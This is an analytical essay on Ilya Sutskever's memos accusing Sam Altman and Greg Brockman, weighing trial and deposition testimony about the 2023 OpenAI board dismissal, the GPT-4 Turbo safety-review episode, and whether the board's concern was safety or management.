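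Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than the screenshots because she was describing, under oath, what Altman had done to her, and lawyers on each side had every reason to look for flaws in her account. It gives first-hand support to the parts of the memo about how he treated her, for which the directors had only second-hand evidence. It lends much less support to the claims about Y Combinator and Stripe, which concern events at other companies.

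She also criticized how the directors used her material, testifying that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

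## What the memos accuse Altman and Brockman of

On the first page of the Altman memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives, and setting them against one another. The passages that lawyers later read aloud mostly describe episodes meant to prove these charges. Sutskever also used the charges to label the episodes, and a single episode could fall under all three. For instance, he introduced a quarrel over who would direct research with the words "Involves Sam lying, undermining Mira, undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya."

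Only the charge of lying is about honesty, since a chief executive can undermine colleagues or play them off against each other without saying anything false. Most press coverage has quoted that charge, but several of the episodes fit the other charges better. Sutskever also repeated the other charges at the trial in May 2026, when, according to Reuters, he confirmed that Altman's conduct had included "undermining and pitting executives against one another."

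The page numbers stamped on the deposition exhibit make it possible to put the known passages back in order:

| Stamped page | Page of the memo | What Sutskever put there |
|---|---|---|
| 528 | 1 | The three charges |
| 529 | 2 | How Altman left Y Combinator and Brockman left Stripe |
| 531 | 4 | A section on Altman "lying to Mira" about a safety review |
| 540–542 | 13–15 | "Pitting People Against Each Other", with examples involving Daniela and Dario Amodei |
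| 548 | 21 | The start of the episode involving Jakub Pachocki |
| 564–566 | 37–39 | "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", with Murati's written review of Altman |
| 570 | 43 | Text messages between Altman and Brockman |

The lawyers read from eleven of the 52 pages, and from most of those they read only a heading or a sentence or two. The longest gap is the fifteen pages after page 548. Those pages may all cover the Pachocki episode, which would then take up nearly a third of the memo, or they may include other episodes not known outside the case.

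### Altman's departure from Y Combinator

Sutskever began with Altman's previous job, at Y Combinator. He wrote that "Sam was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", which he described as "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". If that was true, Altman's conduct at OpenAI was an old habit, and the directors had little reason to expect him to change.

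Sutskever got this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. Some of the wording may also be Murati's. According to Khaleej Times, she used the same phrase, "creating chaos", about Altman at OpenAI in her recorded testimony. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said it about Musk, but this is probably a mistake, because Musk had left OpenAI's board about four years before she became chief technology officer.

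Altman says that Y Combinator never fired him and that he did not resist leaving. Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham has publicly supported him. In a 2024 statement, which Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reprints, Graham said Altman had been running both organisations for several years. By his account, when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Graham's wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else if he planned to work full-time on OpenAI, and Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham said, adding that they would have been just as happy for Altman to stay and find another chief executive for OpenAI.

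Farrow and Marantz gave a different account in The New Yorker, based on interviews with several Y Combinator founders and partners and on documents from the time. By 2018, they wrote, several partners were frustrated enough with Altman's behaviour to complain to Graham, and Graham and Livingston apparently spoke frankly with Altman. Graham then began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. In May 2019 Y Combinator announced that Altman was becoming its chairman. Some months later it edited the post to say he had no formal position there, and it later deleted that line. A securities filing still listed him as chairman as late as 2021, but Altman says he learned of this only much later.

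The article also said Graham had told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Graham replied on Twitter within days. He remembered a partner telling him, after Altman resigned, that some partners had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Altman had assured Graham that they were all happy, so Graham said Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". He added that every president of Y Combinator tends to say the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor had been wrong about it too.

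These accounts are partly compatible. Graham told the reporters that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure", so Altman can truthfully say that nobody fired him, even if people pressed him to leave. The accounts mainly disagree about why they did so. Graham's reason is that Altman had two jobs, but OpenAI announced the subsidiary only in March 2019, after the complaints that Farrow and Marantz describe. That timing slightly favours the reporters' account, although Graham may have known about the plan well before the announcement.

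Graham also has money at stake. Gruber (2026), who writes the Daring Fireball blog, reported that Y Combinator owns about 0.6 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth more than $5 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. His source was one unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors. Gruber thinks the stake doesn't invalidate Graham's opinion, but that anyone quoting Graham on Altman's character should disclose it. He also notes that Graham, despite his corrections, has never simply said that Altman is honest.

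The evidence that people at Y Combinator pressed Altman to leave is now much stronger than what Sutskever had, which was one colleague's report of another colleague's remark. It is still unclear whether they did so because of chaos and infighting, as Sutskever claimed. The New Yorker reports that the partners mistrusted Altman, which is an overlapping but different complaint.

### Daniela Amodei and Murati

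The section headed "Pitting People Against Each Other" starts on page 540, and on the next page Sutskever gave "Daniela versus Mira" as an example. Daniela Amodei was an OpenAI executive until the end of 2020. Sutskever learned of the episode from Mira Murati herself. Nobody read out what Altman allegedly said or did to turn the two women against each other, and Amodei's side is not public.

The episode must have been nearly three years old or more when Sutskever described it. An old example helps to show a *consistent* pattern, because it would mean the misconduct began well before the strains of 2023. It is also harder to check, and by then Amodei was president of a competing company.

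Murati's trial testimony supports the general charge, but no second witness is publicly known to have confirmed this example.

### Dario Amodei's conditions

Below that example, Sutskever wrote "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, was then OpenAI's vice president of research. According to the memo, he wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman was "not taking a firm position" on this.

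Eddy asked Sutskever why he was faulting Altman for Amodei's efforts. Sutskever replied that he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. Asked whether the conditions were fair, he said he did not know them precisely enough, but his overall sense was that they were not, and that Altman "should've rejected them outright".

This is a strange argument for dismissing Altman, because Sutskever got the outcome he thought right. Amodei did not get control of all research, and he left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, while Brockman stayed. Sutskever's complaint can only be about the delay and its effect on the people waiting for an answer. Sutskever was one of them, because he was chief scientist and giving Amodei all of research would presumably have put Amodei above him.

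Judging by what the lawyers read aloud, Altman's fault in this episode was that he gave no answer; he said nothing false. Sutskever classed it as setting people against each other, not as lying. Whether it belongs in that category depends on what Altman was trying to do. If a chief executive leaves a demand like Amodei's open, the person making it has a reason to keep pushing, and the person whose job is at risk has a reason to fight back. Some bosses want that conflict because both sides then have to seek their favor, while others just can't decide. Altman stood to lose either a leading researcher or a co-founder, and by waiting he could keep both for a while.

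Altman's own explanation for his failings is closer to conflict avoidance. He published a blog post on 11 April 2026, five days after The New Yorker's article and a day after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. According to Kotova's summary for the news site Oninvest, he called the article "inflammatory" but apologised to people he might have offended. He wrote that he had made "a lot of mistakes" and was not proud of his fear of conflict, or of how he had behaved in confrontations with the previous board. He was writing about his conduct in general, not about Amodei's demand, but the description fits that episode well, since he faced a fight with Brockman and Sutskever if he agreed and with Amodei if he refused.

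Someone who fears conflict may still lie, because they have a strong motive to tell each side what it wants to hear. Murati's main complaint was that Altman told different people opposite things. An unnamed board member gave Farrow and Marantz a much harsher version of the same idea. In the passage that Daring Fireball quotes, this person said Altman had a strong desire to be liked in any given interaction and an almost "sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving someone. Altman agrees with this critic that he wants to please people, but not that he is indifferent to what happens afterwards.

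Whether Altman was indecisive or deceptive depends on what he said in private. He was indecisive if he told both Amodei and Brockman that he had not made up his mind, but he deceived at least one of them if he let Amodei believe that Brockman was on the way out while assuring Brockman that his job was safe. Sutskever could have testified to what Altman told him at the time, but Eddy moved on to another page without asking.

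On the public evidence, indecision or conflict avoidance explains this episode better than dishonesty does. The facts are also less certain than online summaries make them appear. *OpenAI*, a later post by thezvi about the deposition, reprinted a list of highlights in which it is presented as fact that Amodei wanted Brockman fired and wanted to run all research himself. That claim comes from Sutskever's memo, and Sutskever testified that he did not know precisely what Amodei's conditions were.

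### Pachocki, Sutskever and the direction of research

The episode that begins on page 548 is a better candidate for lying because it involves things Altman said. When asked what the lie had been, Sutskever pointed to the contradictory things Altman had told him and Pachocki. Eddy asked whether he had perceived that as lying, but Sutskever never answered. Agnolucci objected that the questioning was "bordering on harassing the witness", the lawyers argued about relevance, and Eddy moved to page 564.

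In Hagey's account, Altman told two men that they could each direct the company's research. Two people can share that job, so the promises conflict only if each man understood that he would be solely in charge. Even then, Altman lied only if he knew, when he made the second promise, that he could not keep both. He may have changed his mind, or meant each promise when he made it.

Sutskever witnessed half of this episode first-hand, but he was hardly impartial. Pachocki was his rival for authority over research and became chief scientist in 2024, after Sutskever left. The Amodei episode, the only other one that involved Sutskever directly, has the same problem, because his own standing in the company was at risk in both.

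Two days after the dismissal, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed colleagues including Nadella what he called their best understanding of events. He wrote that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam ...". Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) published the opening of the message. Scott was relying on what others had told him, and Microsoft had its own interest in seeing the affair as a quarrel between two men. Even if Sutskever resented Altman, he could still be right about him. His account of the conflicting promises would not depend on his motives if Pachocki confirmed the other half, but Pachocki's version is not public.

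It is also unclear what part Sutskever thought Brockman had played. The line Eddy read from page 548 ends "Joint work with Greg and Jakub?" This could mean that Brockman and Pachocki had acted with Altman against Sutskever, or only that they had been working on something with him. The question mark may be Sutskever's, or it may come from how Eddy read the line.

### Altman's response to Murati's feedback

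On page 564 Sutskever accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati criticised him. The next two pages show a screenshot of her written review of Altman, which contains the criticism. Sutskever also noted that Diane Yoon had attended meetings between Altman and Murati.

Hagey's reporting probably describes the same events. As Al-Sibai retells it, Altman insisted for weeks on bringing a human-resources representative to his one-to-one meetings with Murati, until she promised not to share certain information with the board. In thezvi's account, the head of human resources attended the meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. Yoon ran that department, so she was most likely the one who attended.

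An executive who has just received serious written criticism from a subordinate may have a good reason to want a witness at their next meeting, and a witness can also protect the subordinate. Hagey's version is damaging because of how the meetings supposedly ended. If Altman kept Yoon in the room until Murati agreed to keep quiet, he was using his position to control what the directors heard about him. That would be more serious than anything else in the known parts of the memo, except perhaps the claim about the safety review. The lawyers did not read out enough of these pages to show whether Sutskever made the accusation in that form. Yoon could have said who asked her to attend and why she stopped attending.

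Murati, who supplied most of the evidence for the memos, testified at the trial that Altman undermined her as technology chief, which gives the complaint some support. Bloomberg Government adds that she said he did not always tell the truth. But Khaleej Times also reports her testimony that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors in 2023 for a fuller justification of the dismissal. This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She may have discussed it without favouring it, or she may have changed her mind when the company began to fall apart.

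### The texts with Brockman and the end of the memo

Neither lawyer read out the text messages between Altman and Brockman on page 570, so it is unclear what they were meant to prove. They come four pages after Murati's review. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, one of Murati's complaints was that Brockman reported to her but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Sutskever may have put the messages there to illustrate this, but that is a guess based only on their position.

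Nothing is public from the nine pages that follow, so the known episodes may not be the worst ones. Hagey reported an episode that thezvi considers enough on its own to justify firing Altman. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of the article Toner had published, when McCauley had said no such thing. Sutskever could have checked this by asking McCauley. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever remembered discussing with Altman whether Toner should leave, but he did not testify that Altman had misquoted McCauley. No passage read aloud shows that the episode is in the memo.

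Farrow and Marantz, who saw the full set of documents, described Sutskever's and Dario Amodei's papers together as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor. That description largely matches Sutskever's three charges, and most of the episodes are only alleged.

Altman's defenders have tended to vouch for his character instead of disputing the episodes. After the deposition became public, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that there was plenty to criticise in Altman, as in any significant leader, but that he expected history to show Altman was "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Achiam does not defend the company automatically, and had recently criticised some of its legal tactics in public. thezvi, who quotes him, thinks Altman is still a better head of OpenAI than a generic replacement would be, but has a severe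 problem with lying and manipulation even by the standards of his peers. Neither had seen the events in the memo proved or refuted. Achiam worked for Altman, and thezvi relied mostly on Hagey's reporting and the transcript.

### The Brockman memo

No passage, heading or list of episodes from the Brockman memo is public. Sutskever agreed under oath that he had written a memo about Brockman similar to the one about Altman, that it was critical, and that he had sent it to the board. The court later made him hand it over to Musk's lawyers, but MLex's summary of the ruling gives only the memo's subject, not its contents.

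Hagey gave the most specific description of the Brockman memo, reporting in The Wall Street Journal that it was largely about alleged bullying. That is a different kind of accusation from the three in the Altman memo. Without an example, it is unclear whether Sutskever meant shouting at junior staff, forcing technical decisions through over other people's objections, or something worse. It is also unclear who complained, or whether anyone did so formally.

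Murati's complaint that Brockman bypassed her to go to Altman may help explain why colleagues found him difficult to manage. Brockman was OpenAI's president and reported to Murati, but he also chaired the board that oversaw her boss, Altman. If Brockman disliked one of her decisions, he could take it to Altman, and she had no comparable way to respond. The complaint may be in the Brockman memo, but Hagey reported that Murati told the board about it herself. It counts against Altman as much as Brockman, because bypassing her worked only if Altman allowed it.

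The best-known accusation against Brockman is in the Altman memo. At the bottom of its second page, just after the passage on Y Combinator, Sutskever wrote that he understood Brockman "was essentially fired from Stripe as well". Murati had told him this, but he did not say how she knew, and neither of them had worked at Stripe. "Essentially" could mean anything from a dismissal to a departure that suited both sides. Without a document or named witness, the remark is gossip until someone from Stripe confirms it. It also has nothing to do with whether Altman lied. Sutskever introduced it with "Interestingly", as if it were an aside, and it weakened a page that already relied on a second-hand story.

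Brockman does not seem to have publicly answered either the Stripe remark or the Brockman memo. His one relevant comment, made at the trial, was that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" until the dismissal, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. A lawyer for OpenAI told the court that the men had tried to repair the relationship but that Sutskever had been estranged from both Brockman and Altman ever since. In October 2025 Sutskever said he had last spoken to Brockman about a year and a quarter earlier.

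Sutskever had been Brockman's friend for eight years and might have seen for himself how Brockman treated people, so his memo on Brockman could rest on better evidence than much of the Altman memo, which relied on Murati. It could equally rely on her too. The directors, who had read the Brockman memo, removed him from the board but announced that he would stay on as president. They evidently did not think the memo ruled out his working at OpenAI, although Sutskever had argued that he was unfit to help run it.

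## The accusation about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

Sutskever headed a section on the fourth page of the Altman memo "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Mira is Mira Murati, and Jason is Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. Altman allegedly told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo, a revised version of GPT-4, did not need to go to the DSB, the panel that reviewed models before release. Kwon did not recognise this as his view. There is more public evidence for this accusation than for any other in the memo.

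Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting a lawyer's opinion to a colleague. This accusation is narrower than many retellings suggest, and it is different from accusing him of releasing an unreviewed model or deceiving the board.

### What Altman told Murati and what Kwon wrote

Murati testified in a video deposition that the court played on 6 May 2026. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been "telling the truth when he made that statement". She answered "No", according to The Verge's report, which Techyes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026) reproduces. She said that after speaking with Altman she checked with Kwon, found "misalignment" between the two, and made sure the model went through the DSB's review.

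According to published accounts, Kwon replied to her in writing that he was "confused" about where Altman had got that idea. This is probably the best single piece of evidence in the episode, because Kwon wrote it at the time, to a colleague who needed a practical answer, and had no obvious reason to make Altman look bad. But "confused" is a mild word that Kwon might have used either if he had never said anything of the kind to Altman or if he had said something close to it and Altman had taken it too far.

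The memo may have described Kwon's reaction more strongly. In the October deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, asked Sutskever if he knew whether Kwon had in fact been "disturbed by his discussions with Sam". She was taking him through that section of the memo and seems to have been paraphrasing it. If so, either Murati told Sutskever about a stronger reaction than the written one, or the account was slightly exaggerated by the time it appeared in the memo. Eddy's question also implies that Altman and Kwon had discussed the matter at some point. If they did so before Altman spoke to Murati, Altman could have been misreporting a real conversation.

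The accounts also differ on whom Altman cited. Murati testified that he cited the legal department, while Sutskever wrote in his heading that he cited Kwon personally. If Altman said that Kwon had cleared the model, Kwon's surprise is strong evidence against Altman. If he said only that "legal" had cleared it, he could have heard this from another lawyer without Kwon knowing. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. She did not explain why it mattered, but if someone else was running the legal department by then, Kwon was less likely to know everything its lawyers had told Altman.

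### What Sutskever did not know

Sutskever relied on Murati for all of this. He said in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to.

The first gap affects how serious the episode was, but not whether Altman lied, since a false statement is still false if the listener checks it. A director who believed that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped the panel would have seen a failure of OpenAI's safety procedures, while one who knew what Murati later told the court would have seen an attempt to skip it, or a misunderstanding, that was corrected by one message to a lawyer. The independent directors' public statements don't make clear whether they knew how the episode had ended.

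The second gap matters more to the charge of lying because it concerns motive. Altman had a reason to invent a legal opinion if he wanted to avoid the review. He had much less reason if he was indifferent to it or expected it to go smoothly, and an honest mistake would then be more likely. Sutskever wrote the heading as though he knew Altman's attitude to the review, but two years later he conceded that he had not known it.

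### A lie, a misunderstanding or a careless summary

Altman lied only if he knew, when he spoke to Murati, that the lawyers had not cleared the model. An earlier message from Kwon telling him that the model needed a review would come close to proving that he knew. If Kwon or another lawyer said something that Altman sincerely took as clearance, it was a misunderstanding. The lawyers may also have given a qualified answer, for instance that no review was necessary unless the new version could do significantly more than the old one. If Altman passed on only the part that suited him, he was careless at best, and many people would call that dishonest too, particularly if he did it often.

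The DSB's rules left some room for an honest mistake. The review that Microsoft (2023) described applied to a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and the panel had already reviewed GPT-4. Reasonable people could have disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of the same model or a first release. But the review also included "model capability discovery", or finding out what a model can do. Exempting a model in advance meant assuming some of what the review was supposed to establish, so a careful lawyer would probably have hesitated to tell Altman outright that GPT-4 Turbo could skip it.

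Toner, who is no ally of Altman's, also said at the trial that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to a live update that Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* copies from The Verge. Loose procedures make confusion about who needs approval more believable. This helps Altman less with GPT-4 Turbo than it would have with GPT-4, because the safety board had already been through at least one full review and its requirements should have been more familiar.

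The links in the story are not equally well documented:

| Link | Who has first-hand knowledge | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the lawyers told Altman about the review | Altman, and Kwon or another lawyer | None from the time; only Kwon's later message that he was confused |
| Altman telling Murati that the lawyers had cleared the model | Altman, Murati | Murati's sworn testimony |
| Murati checking with Kwon | Murati, Kwon | Kwon's written reply; Murati's testimony |
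| The model going to the DSB | Murati, the panel's members | Murati's testimony; the panel's records are not public |
| Murati passing the story to Sutskever | Murati, Sutskever | Sutskever's sworn testimony |

The first row is the weakest, and whether Altman lied or made a mistake depends on it. What Altman told Murati may not be in writing either. The Verge describes her as "speaking" with him, so the screenshots may show only her exchange with Kwon, though this is a guess based on one verb.

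It is fairly safe to conclude that Altman told Murati something untrue, since she swore to it and Kwon's message supports her. It is less clear whether he *knew* it was untrue. Murati heard what Altman told her and read Kwon's reply, but nothing in her public testimony indicates that she witnessed any exchange between the two men. Her "No" described how she understood the situation. She had worked closely with Altman for years, and her judgement of him deserves weight. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported that when lawyers asked whether she had found him candid, truthful and honest by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always". But if she read this exchange as a lie because of his record, the reasoning may be circular, since Sutskever was using the exchange to help establish that record.

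Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that competes with OpenAI, so she has some interest in how people see Altman. But according to Khaleej Times, she also told the court that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, which makes it less likely that she made up a story to get rid of him.

### Altman's and Kwon's own accounts

Altman does not seem to have given a public account of the conversation with Murati. He testified later in the same trial, and Molo, Musk's lawyer, began the cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes when Molo pressed him, according to Futurism. The Daily Journal reported that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie. He also acknowledged that he had heard people call him deceptive and a liar.

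These answers do little to show whether this statement was a lie, because almost anyone under oath would have to admit to lying occasionally. Altman could help himself most by naming the lawyer he relied on and describing what that lawyer said.

Kwon's message to Murati is the only account of his that is public. He is still a senior executive at OpenAI, so openly contradicting Altman would be risky for him. He could say with very little risk that he and Altman had simply misunderstood each other, but he does not appear to have done that either. His silence may not mean much, because executives often say nothing about a dispute that is before a court.

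### The three enhancements to GPT-4

The independent directors already had their own reasons to doubt what Altman told them about the DSB. In the winter of 2022, before GPT-4's release, he told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the DSB had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a 2025 summary of Hagey's reporting, gives both figures.

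This is stronger evidence of dishonesty towards the board than the later GPT-4 Turbo episode, because Altman was speaking to the directors themselves rather than to Murati, an executive who worked for him. The board's public reason for dismissing him was that he had not been candid *with the board*, and a false assurance to Murati supports that only indirectly. Toner could also compare what he had said with a record of the panel's decisions, so the case did not depend on anyone's memory of a lawyer's advice.

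This still does not prove that Altman lied. Approvals might have been in progress when he spoke, or staff might have briefed him too optimistically. Without the paperwork or minutes of the meeting, outsiders cannot tell how definite his statement was. Even on the kindest interpretation, he gave the board wrong information about two features that were awaiting a safety decision, and a director had to ask for documents to find the error. The directors mostly worked elsewhere and could not check every statement he made this way.

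### Microsoft's test in India

In the other episode, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the DSB had approved it, although the DSB was a joint panel whose procedures bound both Microsoft and OpenAI. Zvi's later blog post *OpenAI #16* reprints The New Yorker's account of how the news reached the board. As McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

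The details of Microsoft's tests took years to become public. In February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot had alarmed reviewers, the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". That may have been accurate about how the tests began, but Microsoft did not disclose that they later involved GPT-4. According to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. Microsoft afterwards confirmed that they had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after The New Yorker's April 2026 article, but this timing is uncertain.

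Microsoft later counted GPT-4 among the models the panel had reviewed, which was true of the public release in March 2023. Users in India had received their version earlier, before the review was complete.

Altman's part in this is smaller than some retellings suggest. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, so the breach itself was Microsoft's. The complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet about it, which is fair only if he knew. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both statements can be true if the advice came from staff below Altman, or if Microsoft ignored the advice without saying so. By the time of the board meeting, however, at least one employee knew enough to call the test a breach and to think a director should hear about it. It would be surprising if Altman was still unaware by then, though the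 published accounts do not prove that he knew.

If he did know, his silence is hard to excuse. The directors were responsible for a mission that depended on releasing powerful models safely, and OpenAI's largest investor had just bypassed the main procedure for doing so. He may have kept quiet because he thought of it as a problem to settle privately with Microsoft, whose money and computing power OpenAI needed, but the nonprofit board existed to handle exactly this kind of conflict between safety and an investor.

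### Whether these episodes are in the memos

No public source says that the memos mentioned the 2022 approvals or the India test. Hagey and The New Yorker both describe them as the directors' own discoveries, and the passages that lawyers read aloud from the Altman memo don't mention them. The New Yorker, describing Sutskever's memos and Dario Amodei's notes together, lists an occasion when Altman "dissembles about safety requirements". This most likely refers to GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever is known to have written about it and Amodei had left OpenAI well before GPT-4.

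Most of the 52 pages are still unseen, so they could mention the two earlier incidents. Sutskever was a director in 2022 and may have heard Altman's assurance about the three enhancements himself, which would have given him a first-hand example of what he was alleging. But he was writing for Toner, who had found the discrepancy, and McCauley, who had heard about India from the employee after the meeting, so he had little need to tell them. What they already knew may also help explain why a single colleague's account of GPT-4 Turbo persuaded them. They had already caught Altman giving the board wrong information about the same panel, so a third such story would have seemed likely to be true even before they looked at the screenshots.

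## Whether the complaint was about AI safety or about management

The review of GPT-4 Turbo is the only known subject in the Altman memo that involves a safety procedure. Most of the others concern how Altman treated his executives. Yet Sutskever reportedly said in 2023 that Altman should not "have his finger on the button", a much more serious charge than bad management. Commentators still disagree about whether Sutskever and the directors acted out of concern for AI safety or because they thought Altman was a bad manager.

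### The finger on the button

Hao first published the remark in her Atlantic excerpt of May 2025, which quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises the excerpt, he said this to three board members, presumably D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. The New Yorker's version of April 2026 leaves out "for AGI". Accounts differ on whether one director or all three heard the remark. Sutskever may have said it more than once, in slightly different words.

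Sutskever reportedly said this aloud, and neither version of the quotation comes from the memos. He is not known to have confirmed the remark under oath, though he did confirm the memos' opening accusation. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, so the quotation probably comes from someone's memory of a private conversation.

A "finger on the button" usually refers to a head of state with nuclear weapons, who could do irreversible harm with one decision. The words "for AGI" show that Sutskever was talking about who should control a technology that OpenAI had not yet built. Without them, he could have meant only that Altman should not run a powerful company.

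Hao's account of Sutskever's state of mind fits the longer version. By the summer of 2023, Sutskever believed that AGI was imminent, according to his doctoral supervisor Hinton and another person who knew his thinking. He was spending about half his time on safety. He told a group of new researchers that OpenAI would "definitely" build a bunker, with entry optional, before releasing AGI, because governments would want the technology and its core scientists would need protection.

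### The argument for a higher standard of honesty

Sutskever does not seem to have set out his reasoning in full in public, but the remark implies an argument with roughly four premises:

1. OpenAI may be the company that builds AGI.
2. Whoever runs that company will then hold exceptional power, and other people will find it hard to undo that person's mistakes or abuses.
3. People who cannot easily check or reverse a leader's decisions have to rely on the leader's word, so they should demand more honesty than an ordinary board would.
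4. Altman is not honest enough to meet that standard.

If all four are true, Altman should not run OpenAI, even if another company could reasonably keep him.

Hardly anyone in the dispute rejected the first premise, since OpenAI existed to build AGI. People could still disagree about when AGI would arrive. If it was decades away in 2023, the directors could have watched Altman for a few more years. But their chance to remove him depended on who sat on the board, and by Toner's account Altman had already tried to push one director out. Sutskever therefore had a reason to act early even if he was wrong about the timing of AGI.

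Altman accepts much of the second premise. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI's founders felt no single person should control AGI, which was one of their reasons for refusing Musk control of the company. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman also said Musk wanted this control to pass to his children after his death. Altman can reply that he never had such control, since he held no equity and four directors could dismiss him.

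That reply works only if the directors knew what was going on. McCauley told the court that their mandate was to oversee the for-profit company and that "our primary way to do that was being called into question", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A board has little control over a chief executive it cannot believe, even if it can dismiss him. So the second premise is also partly about Altman's honesty, because the more he misled the directors, the closer he came to having his finger on the button alone.

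The third premise sets OpenAI apart from other companies. Liv, a commentator quoted by thezvi, said people should "demand better of the guy who thinks he's building the machine god". One objection is that honesty is only one of the qualities that matter. A chief executive who flatters his colleagues but insists on a safety test may be safer than one who openly tells the board he will skip it. But directors can stop the executive who plans to skip the test, because he has told them.

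But that answer supports a demand for honesty towards the people who oversee the chief executive, whereas most of the known episodes in the Altman memo concern his dealings with people who worked for him. If he promised two scientists the same job, that is only indirect evidence about what he would tell the board about a dangerous model, though someone who avoids awkward conversations with colleagues probably avoids them with directors too. The directors' own experiences, such as receiving wrong information about approvals for GPT-4, support the argument more directly than most of what Sutskever is known to have written.

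Altman rejects the fourth premise. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he blamed the trouble partly on "misunderstandings". Farrow, interviewed in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, described a start-up culture in which founders increasingly think it useful to tell different groups conflicting things. He thought Altman was an extraordinary case even in that culture, because people who expect such behaviour still could not stop talking about his honesty. This shows how widespread the distrust is, but not that any particular statement was a lie.

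The argument does not depend on Altman being more dishonest than other chief executives. If the job demands exceptional honesty, an ordinary amount of dishonesty is enough to disqualify him, but it would probably disqualify many of his possible replacements too.

In October 2025 Sutskever testified that choosing who leads AGI would be like choosing between politicians, which is hard to square with a standard that most politicians would fail. When Eddy asked why he thought so, he answered, "That's how the world seems to work." He added that it was still "worth trying" to find someone better. On this view, a board should ask whether the next person would be more trustworthy than Altman. The passages of the memo that the lawyers read aloud don't address this. Sutskever introduced the comparison to politicians with "Right now, my view is", so he may have expected more of AGI's leaders in 2023.

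### Evidence that safety was the reason

Hao's sources say that by the middle of 2023 Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour was damaging both pillars of OpenAI's mission by slowing down research and "eroding any chance at making sound AI-safety decisions", as Slashdot quotes her. This is the clearest statement that he had safety in mind. But the complaint about slow research suggests that safety may not have been his main concern, since someone who mainly feared that OpenAI would build AGI recklessly might have welcomed a delay.

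Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to safety again at the trial in May 2026, but the link sounds stronger in some news paraphrases than in others. ABC7 News reported his concern that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to a safe environment for AI development. Reuters reported him saying that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. The mention of AGI is outside the quotation marks, so it may have come from a lawyer's question. The fullest quotation is in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, where he objects to an "environment where executives don't have the correct information". That would be a problem for any large project, so he was applying a general point about management to AGI.

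The independent directors had another reason to see dishonesty as a safety matter, since they needed reliable information to protect OpenAI's mission. Fortune reported that Toner told the court the pattern behind the dismissal concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She described an obstacle to the board's work and did not mention a dangerous model or a reckless experiment.

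The board's complaint about ChatGPT was similar. Zilis, who was still a director when OpenAI released it, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times). She is the mother of four of Musk's children, so she has a reason to favour his side, but McCauley also said that the board did not know about the launch in advance. The directors objected that they had no chance to ask about ChatGPT before its release, and neither account suggests that they thought it was unsafe.

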